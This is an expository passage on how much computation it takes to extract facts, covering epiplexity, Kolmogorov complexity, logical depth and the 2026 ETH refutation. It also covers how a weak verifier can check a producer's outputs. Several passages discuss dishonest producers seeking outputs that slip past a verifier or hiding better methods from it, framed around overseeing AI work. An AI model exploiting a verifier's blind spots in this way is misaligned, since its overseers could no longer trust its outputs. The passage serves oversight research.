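The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, written Sₜ(X), and the average length of the compressed data is the time-bounded entropy, Hₜ(X). Roughly, epiplexity is the amount of structure that a reader can find within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that still looks random to that reader.

Take a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Suppose a program that treats the coin as fair is 20 bits long, and one that includes the 90% figure is 60 bits long. The fair-coin program needs 1,000 bits to encode the flips, for a total of 1,020. The longer program needs 469, for a total of 529. If no other program does better, the epiplexity is 60 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469.

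This definition doesn't count the effort of finding a method, even though a short method can be hard to find. In their experiments, however, Finzi and colleagues set a time limit that covers both training a model and using it.

The clearest difference from Shannon's measure appears with pseudorandom generators. Suppose a generator turns a k-bit seed into n bits, and polynomial-time tests can distinguish its output with an advantage of at most ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that the polynomial-time entropy of the output is greater than n − 2 − nε and at most n plus a constant, while its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. For a million bits and a 256-bit seed, the result is roughly this:

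| | A million coin tosses | A million bits from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1,000,000 bits | 256 bits |
| Polynomial-time entropy | about 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |
| Epiplexity | a small constant | a small constant |

The generator is a deterministic program, but it turns 256 bits of time-bounded entropy into about a million. A reader who receives the 256-bit seed can run the generator and predict every bit, so the seed removes almost a million bits of apparent randomness.

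Cryptographers have used related measures for decades. Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Computational relative entropy*, describe two of them. Andrew Yao's pseudoentropy measures how far efficient programs can compress data and still restore it. Under a later definition by Johan Håstad and colleagues, data have a pseudoentropy of at least k bits if no efficient test can tell them apart from data with k bits of true entropy. Both measure apparent randomness, as time-bounded entropy does, and neither has a separate term for structure. (Cryptographers have a separate definition of the knowledge gained from a message, which turns on whether the reader could have produced it efficiently alone.)

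### Experiments with cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to see how structure and randomness separate in practice. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, with one of 256 fixed rules setting a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the row 48 steps after a random row of 64 cells. The first row determines the later one, so the later row's Shannon entropy given the first is zero under every rule.

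The models soon predicted rule 15's repeating patterns almost perfectly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. They made no progress on rule 30, which means its output had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. They kept improving slowly on rule 54 as they used more computation, and its output had moderate time-bounded entropy and high epiplexity. The three programs are almost identical and take equally long to run, so the amount of computation needed to produce an output is a poor guide to how much of it a reader with limited computing power can predict.

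In a second experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on a 32-cell row and hid the first h cells of the starting row from the models. The computation needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with h, as it would if the models were testing all 2ʰ ways to fill in the hidden cells. The program that produced the data did not have to do this because it started with the complete row.

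More computation usually, but not always, reveals more structure. When models predicted the result of rule 54 directly, their epiplexity rose with the computing budget, probably because they learned more about the moving patterns the rule creates. Above a certain budget, models that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. These models had probably learned to apply the rule step by step, which takes a shorter program.

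### When the order of prediction matters

In Shannon's theory, learning X and then Y gives the same total information as learning Y and then X. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for polynomial-time readers if one-way permutations exist. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that matches each n-bit string with a different n-bit string. Let X be a random string and Y = f(X). Then

H(Y) + H(X | Y) > H(X) + H(Y | X) + ω(log n),

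where H is now polynomial-time entropy and ω(log n) is a quantity that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log n. A reader who receives X first can calculate Y, but to a reader who receives Y first, X still looks partly random. The theorem guarantees only a small gap compared with the length of the strings. For a million bits, log₂ n is about 20.

Finzi and colleagues show that no polynomial-time model that fits the forward direction of a one-way function can satisfy Bayes' theorem. In their experiment with eight steps of rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to reverse, the loss of a model that predicted forwards reached the Shannon entropy, while the loss of one that predicted backwards remained above it.

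They also trained models on chess games from the website Lichess. In one version, each game's moves came first and the final position last, so the models could work out the position by following the moves. In the other, the position came first, and the models had to predict the moves that led to it. There was no difference between the versions at small computing budgets, but with enough computation the position-first data had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning that it was harder to predict but the models learned more from it.

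When the researchers trained both models further on new tasks, the position-first model did about as well as the other at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead. This is one comparison on one dataset. Finzi and colleagues also caution that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

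All these figures are estimates, because nobody can search through every program. The quicker of two methods adds up how far a model's prediction loss exceeds its final level during training. It typically gives values several times higher than the slower, more rigorous method, but the two tend to rank similar datasets in the same way. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a low-compute signal for steering a model's training directly. The quicker method uses a principle called symmetry of information, which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge does not hold for programs with a time limit.

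### Symmetry of information and one-way functions

Symmetry of information also holds for Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to individual strings instead of probability distributions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. As Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023), in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, explain, any two strings satisfy

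K(x, y) ≈ K(y) + K(x | y) ≈ K(x) + K(y | x),

with an error that grows only with the logarithm of their length. The proof relies on exhaustive search, so it does not work for programs that must finish within t steps.

Kᵗ denotes the version with that limit. Kᵗ(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that, given as a hint, lets a reader with y produce x in time. In the factoring example, y is the product and x is the pair of primes. With unlimited time, a short factoring program is enough. With a realistic limit, about 1,024 bits are certainly enough, because the hint can contain one factor and the reader can find the other by division.

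One-way functions break the symmetry of information for a reader limited to polynomial time. Let x be a random n-bit string and let y = f(x), where f is a one-way permutation. Describing x takes about n bits, and computing y from x then takes almost no extra bits. Describing y also takes about n bits, but the reader then needs a hint to recover x. This hint must typically be longer than c log n bits for any fixed c. Otherwise there would be only about nᶜ possible hints, and a polynomial-time program could invert f by trying them all.

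Researchers showed in the 1990s that one-way functions rule out time-bounded symmetry of information. Hirahara and colleagues proved a converse for a version of Kᵗ in which programs can consult a shared random string. For this version, one-way functions exist if and only if symmetry fails on average, meaning that some efficient program reasonably often generates pairs of strings that violate it. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) extends the equivalence to programs that make their own random choices.

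Hirahara and colleagues also consider the case where no one-way function can withstand attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. For most pairs from any efficient generator, a reader with that much time would then need a hint only slightly longer than a reader with unlimited computing power would need, so large savings from hints would be rare.

Nobody has proved that symmetry fails for polynomial-time programs, and a proof would settle long-standing open problems. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* that symmetry has been proved to fail for a measure by Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Doubling the running time adds only one bit, so programs may run for exponentially long.

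Goldberg and colleagues also study programs that receive an extra string, not counted in the program's length, and must print either x or a failure message whatever that string is. For factoring, such a program could take a proposed pair of factors as the extra string, multiply them, and print them only if the product is right. They prove that symmetry does hold on average for randomised versions of this measure. The usual argument against symmetry, which relies on one-way functions, no longer applies because the extra string can supply the input that is hard to find. They also give evidence that symmetry still fails for some pairs of strings.

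### Logical depth

Kᵗ measures the length of the hint for a fixed amount of time. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which measures time instead. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he calls an object deep if it contains evidence that it resulted from a long computation.

Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* calls a string d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps contains at least s bits of padding, meaning that a program at least s bits shorter could generate that same program. The padding is evidence against a fast origin, just as unnecessary assumptions count against a scientific explanation.

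A million zeros are shallow, because a short, fast program prints them. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because the shortest program that prints them is little more than a copy of the tosses and runs quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep, because every known short program that calculates them is slow, but nobody has proved that a short, fast one doesn't exist.

For a verifier, the depth of the output matters less than the depth of a fact relative to that output. Bennett calls y deep relative to x if all nearly minimal programs for computing y from x are slow. The product of two large primes is shallow because multiplication is fast. But if factoring is as hard as it seems, the factors are deep relative to the product, because a short program has to search for a long time, and a fast one has to contain many bits of the answer. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) describes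 a related quantity, computational depth, Kᵗ(x) − K(x), which is how much longer the shortest program for x becomes when it has to finish within a time limit t.

According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Bennett first considered defining depth using only the running time of the shortest program. A program a few bits longer might be far faster, so depth would then depend on trivial details. The significance level therefore allows for longer programs, but this does not make depth stable in every case. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) constructs a sequence of strings whose depth grows faster than any computable function at suitable significance levels. Raising the level for each string by one bit makes the depths computable.

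Depth is also difficult to establish. Bennett notes that one can prove with exponential effort that an object is deep, but can never prove that it is shallow.

### A single fixed output

These measures are hardest to apply to a single output that was not drawn from a distribution, such as one particular 2,048-bit number. The goal is to measure how much a hint would help a verifier with that number, rather than with similar numbers in general.

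| Measure | Does it apply to one fixed output? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| V-information and its utility version | Only with a comparison group | The work of finding the best method |
| Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity | Only with a distribution for what the reader predicts | Whether the structure is relevant to the question |
| Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity | Yes | Whether the reader has any reason to believe the hint |
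| Logical depth | Yes | How much the fact would improve a decision |

V-information is trivial if the number and its factors are both fixed. A method that always assigns those two factors a probability of 100% has zero log loss. If V contains that method, the V-entropy is zero even with no data, so no hint can reduce it. The utility version has the same problem, because the best method in V already gives the right response.

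Researchers can assign a value to a single case with pointwise V-information, which compares the probabilities that fitted methods give to the true answer with and without the data. Consider the hundred numbers from 8,001 to 8,100, and a verifier who divides by the first twenty primes. Averaged over all hundred, the divisions provide 0.45 usable bits about whether a number is prime. For 8,051, however, they lower the probability of the true answer, "not prime", from 89% to one in twelve. The pointwise value is

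log₂(1/12) − log₂(0.89) ≈ −3.4 bits.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. The value also depends on the comparison group. If the verifier had treated 8,051 as one of the products of two two-digit primes, it would have been certain from the start that the number was not prime, and the divisions would have provided 0 bits.

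Time-bounded entropy changes just as sharply when the data are fixed. The entropy was about a million bits for a random output of the generator with a 256-bit seed. For one particular output, a short program containing the generator and the right seed can print the string, so the time-bounded entropy can fall to zero. The definition allows this program even if no reader could find the seed. Finzi and colleagues allow the data the reader already has to be a fixed string, but they still treat the data being predicted as random.

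Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth need no distribution, but they are still hard to apply to a single case. Both depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language shifts Kᵗ by a constant number of bits, which is negligible for long strings but could exceed the length of the factors of 8,051. For a yes-or-no question, the shortest hint is at most about one bit, since it can state the answer. A producer could also send the wrong bit, and Kᵗ does not distinguish a hint the reader can check from one the reader must trust.

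Kᵗ itself can be too hard to compute. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient program gets it wrong for a noticeable share of random strings. If one-way functions exist, a limited verifier cannot reliably compute the length of a string's shortest fast description.

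## Where the cost comes from and how firm it is

A hint saves a verifier work only if the fact takes a lot of computation to extract without it. Several of the results above assume that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. Other facts are hard to extract even without that assumption, so how certain the difficulty is depends on its source.

### Four sources of extraction cost

Sometimes the verifier has to search for a solution among a huge number of candidates. The standard example is a problem called 3-SAT, which *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes in terms of on/off switches. The verifier receives a list of rules and has to say whether any setting of the switches obeys them all. Each rule concerns at most three switches and might require, for example, that switch 4 is off or that at least one of switches 7 and 9 is on. The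 rules determine the answer, but 100 switches have about 10³⁰ settings. With a computer a thousand times faster, the verifier could handle only ten more switches in the same time. A better algorithm can save more. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) cites a method from 1985 whose running time for n switches grows roughly as 1.618ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. For 100 switches, 1.618ⁿ is about 10²¹. An index would help only if somebody had already found the answer for the same list of rules.

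Inverting a function is also a kind of search, but the producer may have known the answer from the start. Whoever made a 2,048-bit product chose the primes before multiplying them, while someone who writes a list of rules may not know whether any setting obeys them all. Much of today's encryption uses another example, elliptic curves, which have a rule for adding two points to get a third. The producer chooses a secret whole number k and adds a public point to itself k times. With repeated doubling, this takes at most about 510 additions if k has 256 bits. Recovering k from the result is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* estimates that the standard method, Pollard's rho, takes about 2¹²⁸ operations on the widely used curve P-256. A computer a thousand times faster could handle curves only 20 bits longer. A better algorithm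 might remove the difficulty entirely. A lookup table can also remove it, but only if there are few possible inputs. A table with 10,000 entries is enough to invert any function of a four-digit PIN, but a table for k would need about 10⁷⁷.

The verifier may instead have to compare the output with a large outside collection. Suppose the output is a proposed brand name, and the verifier must check that it is not among the ten million names in an unsorted register. This can take ten million look-ups. An alphabetical index reduces the number to 24, because each look-up halves the range that remains. But building the index requires reading the whole register, so it saves work only if the verifier has many names to check. The index also finds only identical names, not names that sound similar. A faster computer helps if the verifier has its own copy of the register, but not if it must wait for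 a remote database to answer each query.

An output can also take a long time to check because it, or the material behind it, is long. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that uses hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company has broken. At two minutes a page, an expert would need almost 17 hours to read 500 pages. If a single sentence could settle the matter, no algorithm can safely skip a page. Sampling works when the evidence is plentiful. If one page in ten shows a violation, thirty random pages will include at least one of them 96% of the time, but if only one page in 500 does, the chance is 6%. More readers or faster machines shorten the wait in proportion, and a subject index helps if it covers the right subject.

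Theorists can prove that some of the work of extracting information is unavoidable if they specify what the verifier has access to. A verifier who has read half of an unsorted register without finding a name cannot rule out that it is in the other half. There is no comparable proof for 3-SAT, factoring or elliptic curves. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes proving unconditional lower bounds for general models of computation as far beyond current techniques.

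### Worst-case, average-case and concrete cost

The worst-case cost of a problem is the cost of solving the hardest input of each length. The average-case cost is the cost of solving typical inputs from some distribution. The concrete cost is the number of steps, queries or dollars that a particular method needs for an input of a particular size.

A problem can be hard in the worst case and still be easy for most inputs. For example, finding a factor of the product of two random whole numbers is usually easy, because the product is usually even. One-way functions require average-case hardness, because the producer must be able to generate hard inputs together with their answers. Worst-case hardness guarantees only that hard inputs exist, and it might be infeasible to find them.

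Which outputs are typical depends on who chooses them. A verifier's method may work on nearly everything that honest producers make, but a dishonest producer can look for outputs where the method fails. The method's average success on honest producers' outputs then overstates how well it works against a dishonest one.

Theorems about worst-case and average-case running time usually describe how the number of steps grows with the length of the input and ignore constant factors. A verifier has one output to check and a fixed compute budget, so it needs the actual number of steps for that output, and the growth rate can be a poor guide to it. For n = 20, an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs only about a million, while a polynomial algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps needs about 10¹³⁰.

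### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n true-or-false variables in 2ᶜⁿ steps. If c were 0.01, even the best algorithm's running time would double with roughly every 100 extra variables.

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms count the settings that obey every rule in time

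2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor, C. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every c > 0, but the advantage over exhaustive search grows very slowly. The running time of exhaustive search doubles with every extra switch. If C were 1 and the logarithms natural, this running time would double with every 1.4 extra switches for a puzzle of a million switches, and with every 2.8 for a puzzle of 10¹⁰⁰.

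Dias and Lima explain one version of OpenAI's algorithm. If 100 switches fall into two groups of 50 and no rule involves both groups, one can count the good settings of each group separately and multiply. This takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard puzzles don't split this way, so the algorithm creates a family of altered puzzles, one for each value of a parameter T, with the original at T = 0. At certain other values, the puzzle nearly splits into small groups, which makes counting faster. The count is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can reconstruct the polynomial from the counts at those values and evaluate it at T = 0.

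The worked example has three switches. The first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the second requires the same of switches 2 and 3. Five of the eight settings obey both. The algorithm replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3, and the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The slope of the line is −2, so the count at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5. In large puzzles, finding the slopes takes the most computation, because they involve several teams at once.

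In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's parameter choices to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the bound above is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the switches and rules). That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. Szeider also checked the formal statement that OpenAI verified with the proof checker Lean, and found that it correctly states the intended result with a weaker but still subexponential bound.

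Anthropic's algorithm has a similar problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, reports Szeider's figure for it and an improved version that does better:

| Algorithm | Compared with | Smallest input on which it could help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version in the main text | Exhaustive search | 2^(10¹⁰) variables |
| OpenAI, version in the appendix | Exhaustive search | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses |
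| Anthropic, with five clauses per variable | Exhaustive search | 2²⁷⁵⁶¹⁶ clauses |
| Majdoddin's improvement, with one clause per variable | Best known algorithms | about 2⁴²⁰ clauses |

Even 2⁴²⁰ is about 10¹²⁶, so no computer could store such an input. Majdoddin also shows, in a simplified model of the costs, that a class of algorithms including Anthropic's cannot gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A different kind of algorithm might, but with these two, a verifier with 100 switches still needs as much computation as it did before October.

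### Lower bounds, one-way functions and P versus NP

The refutation matters more to theorists, who had used ETH to derive hundreds of conditional lower bounds. One example is the problem of finding the smallest set of junctions in a road network such that every road has a chosen junction at one end or both. Researchers can translate 3-SAT puzzles into this problem without making them much larger, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve 3-SAT quickly. If ETH were true, neither problem could have a subexponential algorithm, but both now have one. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the result does not obviously carry over to problems in which the chosen points must form a connected network. A natural translation of those problems into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, and the extra variables cancel out the saving.

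Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old bounds survive in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any c below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^c for every such c. For the junction problem with n junctions, the hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.99) steps. But the hypothesis is also unproved, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* reports that several conjectures besides ETH fell within a few weeks, including one about how long it takes to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero.

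The refutation does not rule out one-way functions either. A one-way function only has to resist polynomial-time algorithms, and the new algorithms are far slower than polynomial time. Factoring has had a subexponential algorithm, the number field sieve, for decades, yet multiplication may still be one-way.

Translating an inversion problem into 3-SAT can also make it much larger. Long multiplication of two 1,024-bit numbers involves about a million products of single bits, so a direct translation has at least a million variables. Even with C = 1, the new bound would allow more than 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, while trying every possible 1,024-bit factor takes at most 2¹⁰²⁴.

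A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would show that P = NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. One-way functions could not then exist, since anyone can check a proposed input by running the function forwards. Nobody knows whether P = NP, although Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report rumours in *The world is not ending* that AI models were close to settling the question. Most claims that a search or an inversion takes a lot of computation therefore depend on an unproved assumption. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that one-way functions exist, because it would concern the computation needed in the worst case.

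A proof that P = NP, like a refutation of ETH, might make little difference to a practical verifier. If the algorithm took n¹⁰⁰ steps, it would be too slow to use. The proof also would not reduce the number of queries needed to find an overdrawn account in a black-box database, or the number of pages an expert has to read.

### When only some people have the method

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (October 2026) stated that elliptic-curve discrete logarithms lack the subexponential methods that exist for ordinary ones, in which the producer raises a number to a secret power instead of adding points. On October 28, a group including Akshima and Eike Kiltz published a subexponential algorithm for elliptic curves. According to Guan and colleagues, the algorithm relies on the ETH refutations. Kanno, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"),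 discusses another paper on subexponential discrete logarithms, from November 24. ECDSA is a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves.

These algorithms are public, so anyone can estimate how much computation they need. But no one can tell from their growth rate alone whether they need fewer than 2¹²⁸ operations on a 256-bit curve. As in the ETH refutations, a method can be subexponential and still be useless for every input anyone could write down.

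The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 are harder to assess because the companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding the methods and exact dates of discovery. The companies wrote that the weaknesses have always existed. Hours before the announcement, Cook (2026) asked in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* how strong 256-bit elliptic curves would be if the rumours then circulating were true. The companies neither confirmed nor denied those rumours in their statement.

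If the weaknesses have always existed, only knowledge of them changed in 2026. Extracting a secret may now take less computation for someone with the method, but it takes everyone else as much as before. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could do the same. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, in the first half of 2027. Caputo and colleagues report that on December 2 US agencies called for faster upgrades but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

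In July 2026, Anthropic published attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK claim was easier to check. The HAWK attack recovers keys for a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours, so anyone can run the code to see whether it works. The AES attack is only a speed-up, and experts have to examine the argument for it.

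Someone with a fast enough secret method could prove they had it, without revealing how it works, by solving a public challenge that nobody else can solve. But a method that reduced the work from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2¹⁰⁰ would still be too slow to demonstrate, even though it would remove most of the safety margin. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude from the lack of a demonstration that nobody has a faster method.

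The claim that a fact is costly to extract is thus incomplete until it specifies a reader, a budget, a method and a date. For example, recovering k on P-256 is costly in December 2026 for a reader who uses Pollard's rho and can perform fewer than 2¹²⁸ operations. The date matters most when the information must stay costly to extract. A verifier that needs an answer tonight can consider only the methods it has today, but someone encrypting a document that must stay secret until 2036 has to allow for methods not yet discovered. A verifier also cannot reliably infer a producer's computational costs from its own, since the producer may be keeping a better method secret.

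## Hints and proofs that a weak verifier can check

A verifier can sometimes check an output with a small fraction of the computation needed to produce it again. The verifier usually needs a hint, but matrix multiplication is a well-known exception.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B computes each entry of the product from one row of A and one column of B, which takes n multiplications. The product has n² entries, so the total is n³ multiplications, or 10¹² for n = 10,000.

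Suppose the producer sends A, B and a third matrix C, which is supposed to be the product AB. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test for this in 1977:

1. Choose a list r of n random numbers, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two results are the same, and reject if they differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications and gives a list of n numbers. The test does this three times and never computes AB, so one round takes 3n² multiplications, or 3 × 10⁸ for n = 10,000. If C is correct, A(Br) and Cr always match, because A(Br) = (AB)r.

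For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the producer's C has 51 in place of 50. Two of the four possible lists expose the error:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

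A wrong matrix fails for at least half of the lists. Suppose the entry in row i and column j is wrong, and take any list r. Switching the jth number in r between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results in row i by the size of the error. The gap cannot be zero both before and after the switch, so the matrix fails for at least one of the two lists.

Twenty rounds with fresh lists miss an error with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, just under one in a million. They take 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, less than a hundredth of the schoolbook total. The verifier has to keep the lists secret until it has received C, because a producer who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C without being detected.

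The test needs fewer rounds if the random numbers in r come from a larger range. If each number comes from a range of a million values, at most one value of the jth number can hide the error, so a single round has at most a one in a million chance of missing it.

The comparison with the schoolbook method overstates the saving, because faster ways to multiply matrices exist. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n to which any method can reduce the work, up to arbitrarily small margins. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that researchers had lowered the best known value to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the true value to be 2. If the exponent were 2, recomputing the product of very large matrices might take little more work than checking it.

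In October 2026, OpenAI proved that matrix multiplication can achieve an exponent of 9/4, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit algorithm that does so. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can do better. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Lean, a proof checker, can verify OpenAI's proof. Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it rebuilt the proof independently and confirmed it with two separate checking programs.

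Checking a product therefore provably takes less work than recomputing it, at least for large matrices. Freivalds's test needs about n² multiplications, while any method of multiplying needs about n²·²⁵ or more. As Maier explains, OpenAI's paper also gives a bound for each matrix size, which is not part of the Lean proof. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 this is 5 × 10⁸, compared with 3 × 10⁸ for one round of the test with large random numbers. By this bound, the test takes fewer operations for every n above 1,296, but the guaranteed advantage grows only with the fourth root of n.

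### Witnesses for "yes" and for "no"

Freivalds's test relies on the algebra of matrices, and most outputs have no such shortcut. For those outputs, the verifier needs a witness, a short string that lets it check the answer with little computation.

Suppose a host has two tables and a list of pairs of guests who refuse to sit together, and wants to know whether everyone can be seated. A program can put one guest at table 1, everyone that guest refuses to sit with at table 2, everyone those guests refuse to sit with at table 1, and so on. If it succeeds, the seating plan is a witness for "yes", which the host can check against each pair on the list.

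If the program fails, it has found two people at the same table who refuse each other. It can trace back how they were seated there to find a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom refuses the next. For example, Ann refuses Bob, Bob refuses Cal, and Cal refuses Ann. Neighbours in a ring must sit at different tables, so the tables must alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number of guests. The ring is a witness for "no". The host can check Ann, Bob and Cal with three look-ups, even if the list has a million pairs.

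Computer scientists call a program that supplies a witness with every answer a certifying algorithm. The host does not have to trust the program or whoever ran it, because a false seating plan would put a quarrelling pair at the same table, and a false ring would include a neighbouring pair who are not on the list. Finding a seating plan for two tables is already fast, so the main benefit here is reliability. The host can rely on a checked answer even if the program that found it has bugs, as long as the checking program, which is only a few lines long, is correct.

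With three tables, a seating plan is still a witness for "yes", but "no" is harder to prove. Four guests who all refuse to sit with each other would be enough, but many impossible guest lists contain no such group. Nobody knows of a kind of short witness that exists for every impossible list.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a witness that a verifier can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. The three-table problem is among the hardest in NP. If its "no" answers always had short witnesses, so would the "no" answers of every other problem in NP, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

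Software review has the same asymmetry. An input that crashes a program is a witness that the program has a bug, but there is generally no equally short witness that it has none.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Researchers who plan to delegate work to AI systems often rely on checking work being easier than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of sudoku and a large website, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which a user can quickly see is working. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large codebase, but that if a second model points to a possible bug, it is much easier to judge whether the bug is real.

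*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (Wentworth, 2022) disputes the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Wentworth argues that the intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are, by definition, easy to check. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

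A commenter replied that this compares an easy example with the hardest cases. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall, while judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments. But the person who ordered the pile can ask for a taller one, just as someone who asks for a program that halts can send back any program that is too hard to understand.

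Wentworth answered that sending back borderline cases is not enough against an adversary, because the adversary would look for outputs that seem clear but are not. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. He also thought that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

The commenter agreed about arbitrary software, but replied that a security flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, and asked for an example of one that is not. Wentworth answered that a lack of known examples is weak evidence, since people would mostly not notice flaws that they could not recognise even with help. The commenter suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually becomes known, because an attacker can demonstrate a disputed software flaw by using it. The commenter had also looked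 at results from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could recognise the attacks quickly after an explanation.

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the claim that a program has a flaw with the claim that it has none. A single example, called a witness, can prove the first claim, but the second is about every possible input. Another reader objected that repeatedly finding and fixing bugs never gives a reason to trust that none are left. Leike's example supports only the claim about a particular flaw, and a user who sees that a website works has not checked it for security holes.

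As a hint, a producer can attach a proof that a program halts, much as it can send the factors along with a product of two primes. The verifier can then reject any program whose proof it cannot check. This makes the verifier's task much easier, but only if such proofs exist for the outputs it wants and the producer can find them.

### Do surprising facts have short explanations?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If he is right, checkable explanations would be common. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

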